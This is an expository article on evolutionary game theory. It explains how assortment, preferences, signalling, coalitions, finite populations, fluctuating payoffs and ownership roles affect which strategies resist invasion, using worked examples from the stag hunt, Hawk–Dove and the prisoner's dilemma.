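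In the stag hunt, assortment favours the better equilibrium, all-Stag. When r rises from zero to one half, all-Hare's barrier against Stag mutants falls from three quarters to one half, while all-Stag's barrier against Hare mutants rises from one quarter to one half. When r exceeds three quarters, all-Hare's barrier vanishes.

In Hawk–Dove, any assortment lets mutants invade a half-Hawk population. If r is 0.2, a Dove mutant earns 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, compared with the residents' 0.5. The strategy that resists invasion plays Hawk with probability (1 − r)/(2(1 + r)), which is one third when r is 0.2.

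A population of pure Hawks and pure Doves settles at a different mix from one whose animals randomise, because a pure Hawk that meets its own kind always gets a fight and a randomising animal doesn't. Pure Hawks and pure Doves earn the same when the share of Hawks is (1 − 3r)/(2(1 − r)), which is one quarter when r is 0.2. When r reaches one third, pure Hawks disappear, while animals that randomise would still play Hawk a quarter of the time. One calculation covers both kinds of population only when animals meet at random.

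### Which preferences resist invasion

People often choose their actions to suit their preferences, so evolution may act on preferences and only indirectly on strategies. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2012) models this case. Each person inherits a utility function, which can be almost anything, and picks the strategy that maximises it. The resulting payoffs, which need not resemble the utilities, determine how fast each utility function spreads. Partners cannot see each other's preferences, but they behave as if they knew how common each type is.

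The preferences that resist invasion have the form

(1 − k)u(x, y) + k·u(x, x),

where x is the person's own strategy, y is the partner's, and k is a number from 0 to 1. The first part is the person's own payoff. The second is the payoff that x would yield if the partner also chose x, which Alger and Weibull relate to Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on rules one could want everyone to follow. They call someone with such preferences *homo moralis* and call k the degree of morality. When k is 0, the person is purely selfish. Their main result is that evolution selects the degree of morality that equals r.

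A rare mutant who plays x among residents who play y earns (1 − r)u(x, y) + r·u(x, x). Residents with k = r already choose the strategy that maximizes this expression, so a mutant can at best match them by behaving the same way.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, someone with these preferences cooperates when 3k is greater than 1, just as cooperative strategies spread when 3r is greater than 1. Alger and Weibull also analyze a version where each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 7 and the cooperator gets 2. Someone whose degree of morality, k, is at most one quarter never cooperates, and someone whose k is above two thirds always does. Between these values, the probability of cooperating rises with k, reaching two thirds when k is one half. In a game where both partners contribute to a shared good, contributions rise with k from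 the selfish level to the one a benevolent planner would choose.

The theorem assumes that people interact in pairs within a very large population and that r is set outside the model. *Homo moralis* with k = r resists every type that would behave differently as a rare mutant, provided that each strategy such residents might play has only one best reply. The proof that other preferences fail assumes that they lead to a single resident strategy and that the possible mutants include, for every strategy, a type committed to playing it.

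Selection also acts only on behaviour, so other preferences that lead to the same strategy do equally well. The result therefore doesn't show that people reason as Kant recommended. If a person's payoff doesn't depend on the partner's choice, selfish people and *homo moralis* of any degree behave alike, and all of them resist types that fail to maximise their own payoff.

Letting people choose their partners changes the outcome. Wang and Wu (2023), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, assume that two people can leave their partners and pair up if both would gain. When everyone can see everyone else's preferences, selfish types may fail because they get stuck in poor equilibria. Types who care only about the pair's total payoff may fail because they accept an unfair division of it.

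One successful type cares first about the pair's total payoff and then about its own share, but it can lose its advantage when preferences are hidden. A second type gets satisfaction only from partners of its own type, and with them it maximises the total. It does at least as well as any competitor whether or not preferences are visible. Assortment then results from preferences, whereas Alger and Weibull take it as given.

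### The secret handshake

Mutants can get the benefits of assortment without meeting each other more often if they recognise each other and behave differently towards their own kind. Arthur Robson's *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990) constructs such a mutant. It sends a signal that doesn't lower its payoff and that the residents ignore. It plays the residents' strategy unless its opponent also sends the signal, in which case it switches to a strategy that gives a higher payoff when both players use it.

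In a population of hare hunters, these mutants hunt hare with residents and stag with each other. If their share is e, they earn 3 + e on average and the residents earn 3. Unlike ordinary stag hunters, they can invade at any share. Robson's argument applies to any game with several ESSs that have different payoffs, since such a mutant can invade any ESS with a lower payoff than another.

The same trick works only temporarily in the prisoner's dilemma. Among defectors, mutants who cooperate only with those who send the signal earn 2e, while the residents earn 0. Once these mutants have taken over, a second kind of mutant can send the signal and defect. It earns 1 more than they do against every opponent who signals, so it replaces them, and soon everyone signals and defects.

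In the stag hunt, someone who fakes the signal and then hunts hare earns 3 from a partner who hunts stag, less than the 4 they would have earned by hunting stag. The handshake has lasting effects there because hunting stag together is itself an equilibrium. Robson thought the argument also made cooperation ultimately inevitable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but García and van Veelen's later work on indirect invasions gives reason to doubt that cooperation would be permanent.

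If sending the signal slightly lowers a player's payoff, the mutants gain from it only above a minimum share of the population. For the prisoner's dilemma handshake, that minimum is 1% when the signal lowers the payoff by 0.02 per game. The lower payoff also completes a cycle that *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) describes. Cooperative signallers replace defectors, and defecting signallers then replace the cooperative ones. Plain defectors return because they do better without a signal that no longer brings any benefit.

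A new group can then start again with a different signal. Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, proved that cooperation occurs half the time on average as mutation becomes extremely rare. In their simulations with more frequent mutation, cooperation could last for long periods. A large gain from mutual cooperation and a small gain from exploiting a cooperator generally helped cooperation, though in some cases a larger gain from exploitation led to more of it.

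*The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026) simulated 1,800 individuals with 100 possible signals of different costs. Each individual inherited its tendency to send each signal and its response to each signal. In the prisoner's dilemma, signals that attracted cooperation also attracted exploiters, so the leading signals kept changing. Cooperation survived, but defection was more common, and the most common outcome was for one partner to cooperate while the other defected. In the stag hunt, the population reached almost complete cooperation and settled on a few low-cost signals. When the individuals lived on a grid and played only with their neighbours, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose substantially.

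The handshake works only if nobody already uses the signal and residents don't respond to it in a way that hurts the mutants. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) reviews both conditions. Suppose two players earn 2 each if both choose X, 1 each if both choose Y, and nothing if their choices differ. The residents choose Y, but they switch to X against anyone who sends an unfamiliar signal. Mutants who signal and then choose Y against residents, expecting them to choose Y too, earn nothing in almost all their games. The residents lose only in their rare meetings with mutants.

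*Neutrally stable outcomes in cheap-talk coordination games* uses such punishments to construct populations that resist small invasions even though they often play the worse equilibrium. These populations are only neutrally stable. While nobody sends the unfamiliar signal, residents who wouldn't punish it earn as much as those who would, so they can spread by drift until the handshake works. This is an indirect invasion.

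Biologists call the same idea the greenbeard effect. According to the review *Selfish genetic elements*, a greenbeard gene gives its carriers a visible label, the ability to recognise that label in others, and a tendency to help those who have it. Hamilton proposed the idea as a thought experiment, and Richard Dawkins named it after an imaginary green beard. Biologists have since found examples in yeast, slime moulds and fire ants.

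*Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations* describes the same weakness found in Robson's prisoner's dilemma. If the label and the behaviour can evolve separately, defectors who display the label receive help without giving any.

In the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum*, single cells gather into a body in which some die to form a stalk and others become spores. The cells recognise each other through a matching pair of genes, *tgrB1* and *tgrC1*. *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum* reports that cells whose *tgrB1* doesn't work cheat their partners in mixed groups, but only if the partners' genes are compatible with their signal. These cheaters produce few spores when they develop among their own kind, which the study suggests is why natural selection removes them. Assortment, which helps cooperators invade, would then also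 limit the cheaters.

### Invaders and coalitions

Game theorists have their own equilibrium concepts for several players deviating together. In 1959 Robert Aumann proposed what is now called the strong equilibrium, in which no group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together. In 1987 Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston defined coalition-proof equilibrium, which has to withstand only the joint deviations that the group's members would then have no reason to abandon. In a two-player game, an equilibrium is coalition-proof if no other equilibrium is better for both players.

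These notions and the ESS often give different results. The second row of the table uses Easley and Kleinberg's version of the stag hunt, in which a hare hunter earns 4 when the other player hunts stag.

| Equilibrium | ESS | Strong | Coalition-proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-Hare, ordinary stag hunt | yes | no | no |
| All-Stag, lone hare hunter earns 4 | no | yes | yes |
| Defection, prisoner's dilemma | yes | no | yes |
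| Half-Hawk, Hawk–Dove | yes | no | yes |

Two hare hunters could agree to hunt stag and earn 4 each instead of 3. Rare Stag mutants have no such agreement and no way to find each other, so they nearly always meet hare hunters.

All-Stag with the altered payoff fails for a different reason. No pair of players could improve on 4 each, so no coalition would leave. But Hare mutants, which tie with the residents at first, spread until everyone earns 3. Mutants spread if they do better than the residents at the time, even if everyone, including them, ends up worse off, whereas a coalition leaves only if its members become better off than they were.

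Assortment and signals make invaders more like a coalition. When r is 1, mutants meet only each other, and a strategy resists them only if no other strategy earns more against itself than the resident strategy does against itself. This rules out any profitable deviation in which two players switch to the same strategy. With random meeting and a secret handshake, the invaders' success depends on whether their agreement is stable against further deviations by its own members, which is the distinction between strong and coalition-proof equilibrium. Defection is not a strong equilibrium, so mutants using the handshake can displace it for a time, but it returns because it is coalition-proof.

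Wang and Wu's partner choice lets two people leave their partners for each other if they can agree on a plan that benefits both and that neither would want to break. The plan may assign them different roles at random. In Hawk–Dove, two half-Hawk players could toss a coin to decide who plays Hawk and who plays Dove. Each would then earn 1 on average instead of 0.5, and neither would gain by ignoring the coin. Mutants who all play one strategy and ignore the coin cannot coordinate their roles this way.

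In some games the two approaches agree. *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (2020) studies players who want to coordinate but privately differ over which outcome they prefer, and who can talk before they choose. In the equilibria that withstand further talks, players never miscoordinate, and they choose the outcome both prefer whenever there is one. These equilibria are also evolutionarily stable.

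## Small populations and chance

The conditions for an ESS assume a population so large that one individual makes no difference to the mix of opponents the others meet, and that chance averages out. Neither assumption holds in a herd of thirty deer. A single mutant makes up a noticeable share of every other animal's opponents, and chance births and deaths can outweigh a small difference in payoff.

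### Nobody plays against themselves

Bernergård and Wärneryd show that some equilibria of an infinite population disappear in a finite one because individuals never meet themselves. Suppose two players earn 1 each if they make the same choice and nothing if they don't. In an infinite population, an even split between the two choices is an equilibrium. In an evenly split population of n, each player has n/2 − 1 possible opponents who make the same choice and n/2 who make the other. The player expects to earn (n − 2)/(2(n − 1)), but would expect n/(2(n − 1)) after switching. For ten players, these are 4/9 and 5/9. The gain from switching, 1/(n − 1), shrinks as the population grows but never reaches zero, so no finite population is in equilibrium at an even split.

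In Hawk–Dove, the even split survives the same correction. Among five Hawks and five Doves, a Hawk expects 6/9 and would get 5/9 as a Dove, while a Dove expects 4/9 and would get 3/9 as a Hawk. Each action does badly against itself, and players meet slightly fewer of their own kind, so they do better to keep their action. Bernergård and Wärneryd prove that in games with two actions, an equilibrium that mixes both survives exactly when it is neutrally stable. With three actions, neutral stability is not always enough. The equal mix in rock-paper-scissors is neutrally stable, but in a population divided equally between the three actions, each rock player faces one fewer opponent playing rock than playing paper or playing scissors. Scissors lose only to rock, so the rock player would gain by switching to scissors.

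### Spite

When one member of a small population deviates, it changes everyone else's payoff as well as its own. Nash's condition compares the deviator's payoff with what it would have earned by not deviating. Selection depends instead on how the deviator's payoff compares with the others' payoffs after the deviation. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, redefined an ESS using this second comparison.

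In a population of N with a single mutant, the mutant meets only residents and earns u(m, s). Each resident has N − 2 residents and one mutant as possible opponents, so it earns

[(N − 2)u(s, s) + u(s, m)]/(N − 1).

Schaffer's equilibrium condition requires that a single mutant earn no more than the residents, and a stability condition applies the same comparison to more than one mutant. As the population size N grows, the residents' payoff approaches u(s, s) and the equilibrium condition becomes that of a Nash equilibrium.

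In a small population, a strict Nash equilibrium can fail to resist a single mutant. Suppose residents earn 3 against each other, a mutant earns 2.9 against a resident, and a resident earns nothing against the mutant. The resident strategy is a strict Nash equilibrium because deviating from it lowers a player's payoff from 3 to 2.9. In a population of 11, however, each resident meets the mutant a tenth of the time and averages 2.7, while the mutant meets only residents and averages 2.9. In a population of N, the residents average 3(N − 2)/(N − 1), which is below 2.9 when N is 30 or smaller, equal to it at 31, and above it in larger populations.

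Biologists call it spite when an individual lowers its own payoff in order to lower others' payoffs more. For example, two rivals compete for a prize worth 4. Each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, and each unit of effort lowers its own payoff by 1. In the Nash equilibrium, each makes an effort of 1 and earns 1 on average. If one rival doubles its effort, its average payoff falls to 0.67, but the other's falls to 0.33. If these two are the whole population, Schaffer's condition holds only when both make an effort of 2, which leaves each with an average payoff of 0.

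Researchers have found the same tendency in richer models. According to *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests*, when entering a contest is costly, players enter more often and try harder under the finite-population ESS than under Nash equilibrium, and together they may spend more than the prize is worth. Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, apply Schaffer's concept to small groups of players, such as the countries of one region, who choose between a peaceful division and violent conflict. Evolutionarily stable players reject some divisions that players in a Nash equilibrium would accept.

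Schaffer also found that in the Hawk–Dove game, the stable strategy plays Hawk more often in smaller populations. With the payoffs used in earlier sections, where half-Hawk is the ESS of an infinite population, the condition gives a probability of N/(2(N − 2)) for playing Hawk in a population of N. That is 62.5% in a population of 10 and 51% in a population of 100. With four animals or fewer, the stable strategy is to play Hawk every time.

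The half-Hawk strategy is therefore slightly wrong in every finite population. A pure Hawk mutant and a half-Hawk resident each earn 0.5 against a resident, but a resident who meets the Hawk earns −0.5. A lone Hawk thus does slightly better than the residents. With three Hawks the payoffs are equal, and with four or more the Hawks do worse. Neill (2004), in *Evolutionary stability for large populations*, derives this break-even number in general and shows that it doesn't depend on the population's size. If luck in reproduction is negligible, selection keeps about three Hawks in a population of a thousand or a million.

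Three mutants in a million do no harm by themselves, but Neill constructs a game in which two kinds of mutant earn enormous payoffs from each other. Selection keeps a few mutants of the first kind in the population, and when the second kind arrives, the two together replace the residents. This resembles the indirect invasions described earlier, except that the first mutant doesn't need luck to persist.

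Neill therefore proposes a different test for populations that are large but finite. If a mutant earns as much against a resident as another resident does, the resident must earn more than the mutant when the two meet, and must do at least as well against the mutant as another mutant would. Some mutants that are neutral in the infinite model are not neutral under this test. Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation still tie because all four payoffs between them are the same.

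### The chance of taking over

Schaffer and Neill compare average payoffs and leave out chance. In a finite population, chance can eliminate a mutant with a higher payoff or spread one with a lower payoff to everyone. Biologists measure how likely a mutant is to take over with the fixation probability, the chance that the descendants of a single mutant eventually make up the whole population.

The usual model is the Moran process. At each step, one individual reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen individual, so the population size stays constant. Fitness is 1 − w + w × payoff, where w, the strength of selection, runs from 0 to 1. When w is 0, the game has no effect on reproduction, and when w is 1, fitness equals payoff. In an infinite population, w affects only the speed of change, but in a finite one it can also change the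 outcome.

The number of mutants moves up or down by one at a time. Let r₁ be the residents' fitness divided by the mutant's when there is one mutant, r₂ the same ratio when there are two, and so on. Whenever the number of mutants changes from i, the odds are rᵢ to 1 that it falls. The fixation probability of one mutant is then

1/(1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + … + r₁r₂···r₍N−1₎).

For a neutral mutant every ratio is 1, and the formula gives 1/N, as expected when each of the N individuals is equally likely to be the ancestor of the whole future population. This makes 1/N the natural baseline for comparing other mutants.

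In 2004 Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, used it to define a stable strategy for a population of size N. A strategy qualifies if, for every mutant strategy,

1. a single mutant has lower fitness than the residents, and
2. the mutant's fixation probability is below 1/N.

The first condition is the same as Schaffer's, except that it doesn't allow ties. The second rules out mutants that start at a disadvantage but do well enough once they are slightly more common to take over more often than a neutral mutant would.

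Whether a strategy passes can depend heavily on the population size N, as in the following game from *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004).

| Row player's payoff | against A | against B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1 | 1.02 |
| B | 3 | 1 |

Strategy A earns more than B against either opponent, so if fitness equals payoff, A always wins in an infinite population. But a player earns about 2 more against A than against B. Playing B therefore lowers an individual's own payoff a little and its competitors' payoffs much more.

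| Population size | Lone A does better than B residents | A takes over more often than a neutral mutant | Lone B does better than A residents | B takes over more often than a neutral mutant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 21 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 22 to 30 | no | no | no | yes |
| 31 to 50 | no | no | no | no |
| 51 to 101 | no | yes | no | no |
| 102 and over | yes | yes | no | no |

Taylor and colleagues prove that only eight of the sixteen possible rows can occur in any game with two strategies. In an infinite population, only three cases are possible: one of the two strategies always wins, the two coexist, or each resists invasion by the other.

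In the extreme case, a player's choice has no effect on its own payoff. An example is Nash's game of favours, in which every combination of strategies is an equilibrium. If meeting a player who does the favour is worth 3 and meeting one who doesn't is worth 1, both types earn exactly the same in an infinite population. In a finite population, those who withhold the favour always earn slightly more, because they never play against themselves. A single withholder takes over a population of favour-givers with probability 3/(2N), three times the probability of the reverse.

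### The one-third law

The formula for the fixation probability is hard to interpret, but it becomes simple if selection is weak and the population large. Nowak and colleagues found that a single mutant is then more likely to take over than a neutral one if

u(m, m) + 2u(m, s) > u(s, m) + 2u(s, s).

Suppose both strategies are strict equilibria, selection is weak and the population is large but finite. Under the one-third law, a single mutant is then more likely to take over than a neutral mutant would be if and only if the residents' invasion barrier is below one third. In a deterministic model, mutants that start below the barrier always die out, however low it is.

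*The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics* (Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak, 2007) later explained the number. When selection is weak enough, the number of mutants changes almost as it would if they were neutral. Starting from one neutral mutant, the Moran process spends N/j steps on average with exactly j mutants before one type takes over. In most of these steps, an individual replaces another of its own type, so the number of mutants stays the same. The chance that a step changes the number is 2j(N − j)/N². Multiplying this by N/j gives the average number of changes that happen while there are j mutants, 2(N − j)/N.

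Suppose one mutant appears in a population of 100 and neither type has an advantage. The number of mutants then rises and falls by chance, and the expected number of visits to each value, counting the start, is 1.98 for one mutant, 1 for fifty and 0.02 for 99. Low numbers of mutants carry the most weight because most invasions end early. In a large population, averaging the mutants' share with these weights gives one third, so over a whole invasion both types meet residents twice as often as mutants. The mutant's average payoff is therefore [u(m, m) + 2u(m, s)]/3 and the resident's is [u(s, m) + 2u(s, s)]/3. Under the one-third law, the type with the higher average has the advantage.

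In the stag hunt, where a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a hare is worth 3, all-Stag is a strict equilibrium. Yet under the one-third law, selection favours takeover by a single Hare mutant, because 3 + 2 × 3 = 9 is greater than 0 + 2 × 4 = 8. All-Stag resists Hare mutants only until they make up a quarter of the population, which is less than the third that the law requires. Selection opposes takeover by a single Stag mutant among hare hunters, because 4 + 2 × 0 = 4 is less than 3 + 2 × 3 = 9.

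The effect is small. With 100 hunters and a selection strength of 0.001, a Hare mutant has a 1.02% chance of taking over and a Stag mutant has a 0.92% chance, compared with 1% for a neutral mutant. The Hare mutant's chance is still above the neutral 1%, so all-Stag fails the second condition for stability in a finite population. It meets the first condition with six or more hunters, because a lone hare hunter then earns less than the others.

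Nowak and colleagues focused mainly on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier and an average of ten rounds, unconditional defection is a strict equilibrium against tit-for-tat, but its barrier is only one eighteenth. Under weak selection, a single tit-for-tat player has an advantage in any population of three or more. The advantage requires an average of more than 8.5 rounds in a population of three, more than 5.5 in a population of four, and more than 2.5 in a large population. Selection can therefore favor the first step out of defection in the cycles described earlier.

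At a fixed strength of selection, cooperation is most likely to start in populations of intermediate size. A tit-for-tat player's first cooperative move helps a competitor too much in a very small population, and in a very large one selection acts against tit-for-tat for too long before the strategy becomes common.

### How weak selection has to be

The one-third law holds only if selection is weak relative to population size, so that the product Nw is well below 1. Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size in evolutionary game theory*, show that the result depends on the order of the two limits. If selection becomes weak first and the population then grows, the one-third law follows. If the population grows first, a mutant that earns less against residents than they earn against each other is always less likely to take over than a neutral one. Selection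 then opposes the replacement of a strict equilibrium, whatever its invasion barrier.

In a stag hunt where fitness equals payoff, the strongest selection the model allows, one Hare mutant takes over a group of 10 stag hunters with a probability of 16%, above the neutral 10%. In a group of 100, the probability falls to 0.13%, about an eighth of the neutral 1%. Ohtsuki and colleagues add that stronger selection only makes the requirement stricter. If the residents' barrier is above one third, a mutant has no advantage at any value of Nw, as long as w itself is small.

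Nowak and colleagues prove that for given payoffs and a given strength of selection, a mutant's fixation probability against a strict equilibrium falls to zero as the population grows. They also show that for any population size, however large, some payoffs make a strict equilibrium very easy to replace. Suppose two mutants who meet earn an enormous payoff, and a resident earns nothing from a mutant. To take over, a lone mutant then only has to produce one surviving offspring before it dies. If fitness equals payoff, its chance of doing so in a large population is u(m, s)/(u(m, s) + u(s, s)), which is close to one half if the mutant earns almost as much against residents as they earn against each other.

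According to *Universality of weak selection (2010)*, Lessard and Ladret showed that, within its limits, the one-third law holds for a huge number of the random processes that population geneticists use, not just the Moran process. The law requires a constant population size. *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants (2016)* reports simulations of growing populations in which stronger selection could help a mutant even when the residents' barrier was a third or more. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* suggests that no such rule may hold when population size fluctuates.

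One comparison does not depend on the order of the limits. Sample and Allen prove that a mutant is more likely to replace the residents than they are to replace it if

u(m, m) + u(m, s) > u(s, m) + u(s, s).

Economists then call m risk-dominant, meaning it is the better choice against an opponent equally likely to play either strategy. In the stag hunt, Hare is risk-dominant because its payoffs against the two strategies add up to 6, while Stag's add up to 4.

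### Mutation that never stops

A fixation probability is the chance that a single mutant's line takes over the population rather than dying out. If mutants keep arriving, no takeover is permanent. When they arrive so rarely that each line has died out or taken over before the next mutant appears, the population jumps between uniform states, and the two fixation probabilities determine the share of its time it spends in each. A population of 100 hunters with a selection strength of 0.001 hunts hare slightly more than half of the time. Taylor and colleagues report from a companion paper that a small population may spend almost all its time at a spiteful strategy, even one that earns less than its rival against every opponent.

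Economists studied the same question with a different model, in which individuals move quickly to the better strategy and mutation only occasionally disturbs them. In 1990, Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced the idea of a stochastically stable state, in which the population still spends a substantial part of its time when mutation becomes extremely rare. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, and Young, in an article that year, showed that stochastic stability can select one convention from several strict equilibria.

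The method is to count the mutants needed to move the population from one equilibrium to the other. In a population of 100 stag hunters, if i of them switch to hare, a hare hunter earns 3 and a stag hunter earns 4(99 − i)/99. The stag hunter earns less once i reaches 25, and the rest of the population then switches to hare. Starting from all-Hare, stag does better only once 76 hunters have switched. If each hunter switches by accident with a small probability e, the chance of leaving all-Stag in one generation is roughly proportional to e²⁵, and the chance of leaving all-Hare to e⁷⁶. As e shrinks, the chance of leaving all-Hare becomes negligible compared with the chance of leaving all-Stag, so the population spends nearly all of its time hunting hare. Only all-Hare is stochastically stable, although everyone would be better off at all-Stag.

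In a game with two strict equilibria, the method always selects the risk-dominant one, whose barrier is above one half. Mailath and colleagues note that if the two strategies have the same worst payoff, this is also the equilibrium that gives everyone the higher payoff. For instance, if two players earn 2 each when both choose X, 1 each when both choose Y and nothing when they differ, a third of the population switching is enough to tip it from Y to X, but tipping it back takes two thirds.

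The difficulty is the waiting time. Suppose each of the 100 stag hunters has a 1% chance of switching by accident in each generation. The chance that at least 25 switch at once is about 10⁻²⁷. At one generation per second, the expected wait is around two billion times the age of the universe. A population that starts at all-Stag will in practice stay there, so its starting convention is a better prediction than the stochastically stable one.

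The wait is short in a small group. Among eight hunters, two accidental switches are enough to leave all-Stag, which happens about once in 370 generations at the same error rate. Leaving all-Hare takes seven switches, which happen together about once in ten trillion generations. The wait is also shorter when hunters meet only their neighbours. If 100 hunters stand in a ring and each hunts only with the two beside it, a stag hunter with one hare-hunting neighbour averages 2 from stag and would get 3 from hare, so it switches. About once in a hundred generations, two adjacent hunters switch to hare together by accident, and they convert their neighbours, who convert theirs, and so on round the ring.

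Slower or less accurate learning also changes the calculation. If individuals sometimes copy a strategy that earns less, as in the Moran process, a single mutant can start a drift towards the other convention, so the population doesn't need 25 mutants at once. Such models don't always select the same equilibrium as the mutant-counting method.

The counting also assumes that accidents are equally frequent in both conventions. If hare hunters experiment one time in ten and contented stag hunters one time in 10,000, the chance of leaving all-Hare is proportional to 10⁻⁷⁶ and the chance of leaving all-Stag is proportional to 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so all-Stag is the state that lasts.

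### Payoffs that change from generation to generation

Chance can also affect the whole population at once, as when a drought changes the payoff from fighting over food. These effects don't average out in a large population. Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so a strategy's long-run success depends on the average of the logarithm of its fitness, which is lower when fitness varies more for a given mean fitness. For example, a type that multiplies by 1.6 in good years and by 0.5 in bad ones has a mean growth rate of 5% a year if the two are equally common, but it shrinks by 20% over one good year and one bad year.

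Kroumi (2026), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Stability under Random Payoffs*, completed a classification of which equilibria resist mutants when payoffs vary at random. The model has an infinite population and separate generations. In each generation, a new table of fitnesses is drawn at random, independently of earlier ones, and applies to both residents and mutants. A resident strategy is a stochastic Nash equilibrium if no mutant has a higher average log fitness against residents than residents have against each other. Kroumi proves that at least one such equilibrium always exists.

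The classification then applies up to three tests to each mutant.

- If the mutant's average log fitness against residents is lower than theirs, the residents resist it, and its share shrinks exponentially.
- If the two averages are equal, the mutant and the residents must have the same fitness against residents in practically every generation, and not just on average. What matters next is who does better against mutants, measured relative to the residents' fitness in the same generation. If the residents do better on average, they resist, but the mutant's share falls only in inverse proportion to time. If the mutant does better, it escapes, meaning that it is certain to rise from a very small share to some larger threshold.
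- If these averages are equal too, the type whose fitness against mutants varies less has the advantage. The residents resist if the mutant's fitness varies more, and otherwise the mutant escapes. If the two fitnesses are identical in every generation, the mutant's share never changes.

Other researchers had established the first two tests. Kroumi's contribution was mainly the third, together with the speeds and waiting times.

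The first test can separate strategies with the same average fitness. In one of Kroumi's examples, a mutant's fitness against residents is 3/8 or 13/8 with equal probability, and the residents' fitness against each other is 11/8 or 5/8. Both average 1, but the mutant's fitness varies more, so the residents will probably resist invasion. In 5 of 20 simulated runs that began with 0.1% mutants, the mutants were lucky early on and the population settled into a stable half-and-half mix.

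Fluctuating payoffs can also let mutants invade a strategy that is an ESS in the average game. Consider rock-paper-scissors with a fitness of 1 for a tie and 0.1 for a loss, where a win is worth 3.0 in half of the generations and 1.2 in the other half. With the average value of 2.1, the equal mix is an ESS. Mutants that favour one action tie more often among themselves, which hurts them when a win is worth 3.0 and helps them when it is worth 1.2. Everyone's fitness is lower when a win is worth 1.2, so the same gain counts for more in relative terms, and the mutants invade. The residents would resist if the two values were closer together.

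Random variation in payoffs can also make a strategy stable. Suppose a game has two options, and players who choose the same one each get 2.4 in half of the generations and 1.6 in the rest. Players who choose differently get 1.6 when matching players get 2.4, and 2.4 when matching players get 1.6. Every payoff averages 2, so if payoffs were constant at their averages, every mutant would be neutral. Residents who choose between the two options with equal probability earn 2 in every generation. A mutant that favours one option also averages 2 against its own kind, but its payoff varies between generations, and this variation slowly eliminates it.

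In a game with two actions and constant payoffs, a strategy is an ESS if it resists both pure mutants. Kroumi shows that this test can also fail when payoffs fluctuate. In one game, residents who play each action half the time resist both pure mutants, but not mutants that play the first action between 25% and 50% of the time.

Such escapes can be extremely slow. In simulations, a mutant that plays the first action 44% of the time took about 13 million generations on average to grow from 2% of the population to 2.5%. For mutants that play it between 25% and about 42% of the time, escape is certain, but the average waiting time is infinite because a few runs take so long. An observer could not tell such a population from a stable one. Kroumi's model also leaves out random variation in individual births and deaths, which may well outweigh forces this weak in a finite population.

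## Contests in which the players have different roles

So far, the two animals in a contest have been indistinguishable. In nature, one of them has usually arrived first, is bigger or has more to lose, and both animals can often see which one it is. Such a difference can settle a contest even if it doesn't affect who would win a fight, and it changes which equilibria resist invaders.

### Equilibria that need a tiebreaker

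Besides the half-Hawk mix, Hawk–Dove has two Nash equilibria in which one player plays Hawk and the other plays Dove. With the payoffs used earlier, the Hawk earns 2 and would earn 1 as a Dove, while the Dove earns 0 and would earn −1 as a Hawk, so both equilibria are strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia's statement that the game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies is true only of equilibria in which both players do the same thing.

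A population without roles can't reach these unequal equilibria, because its members have no way to decide who plays Hawk. Riechert and Hammerstein (1983), in *Game Theory in the Ecological Context*, illustrate this with the game of Chicken, which has the same structure. Two drivers head straight for each other. If only one swerves, that driver pays the other $10, and if neither does, repairs cost each of them $100. The equilibrium is for each to swerve 90% of the time, and each loses $1 a round on average. If a coin toss decided who swerves, both would break even. (Riechert and Hammerstein settled the order of their names on the article with one round of Chicken.)

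### Respect for ownership

Suppose that every contest is between the owner of a territory and an intruder, that both know which is which, and that each animal is the owner in half of its contests. Suppose also that ownership affects neither the value of the prize nor the odds of winning a fight. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, call this an uncorrelated asymmetry. They doubted that any real difference between two animals is completely without effect on these things, but they analysed the case to show that a difference can settle contests without such an effect.

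A strategy must now specify what to do in each role. Biologists call the rule "Hawk as owner, Dove as intruder" Bourgeois. The table compares it with the reverse rule, "Dove as owner, Hawk as intruder", and with three strategies that ignore ownership.

| Row player's payoff | against Bourgeois | against the reverse rule | against half-Hawk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bourgeois | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reverse rule | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
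| Hawk | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dove | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half-Hawk | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When two Bourgeois players meet, the owner gets 2 and the intruder gets 0, an average of 1. A Hawk among Bourgeois players gets 2 as an owner but −1 as an intruder, because the owner fights back. A Dove gets 1 as an owner and 0 as an intruder. A mutant that plays Hawk with probability p as an owner and q as an intruder earns (1 + p − q)/2. This is highest only when p is 1 and q is 0, which is Bourgeois, so Bourgeois is a strict equilibrium. The same calculation with the roles exchanged shows that the reverse rule is a strict equilibrium too. Each resists invasion by the other until the mutants make up half of the population.

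The half-Hawk strategy is an ESS when there are no roles, but not when players have different roles. Bourgeois mutants earn as much as half-Hawk residents in contests with residents, but in contests with Bourgeois mutants they earn 1 and residents earn only 0.5, so they can invade whatever their share of the population. Mutants with the reverse rule can do the same. If both kinds of mutant are present, the more common one spreads and the other declines, so the rule the population ends up with can depend on chance.

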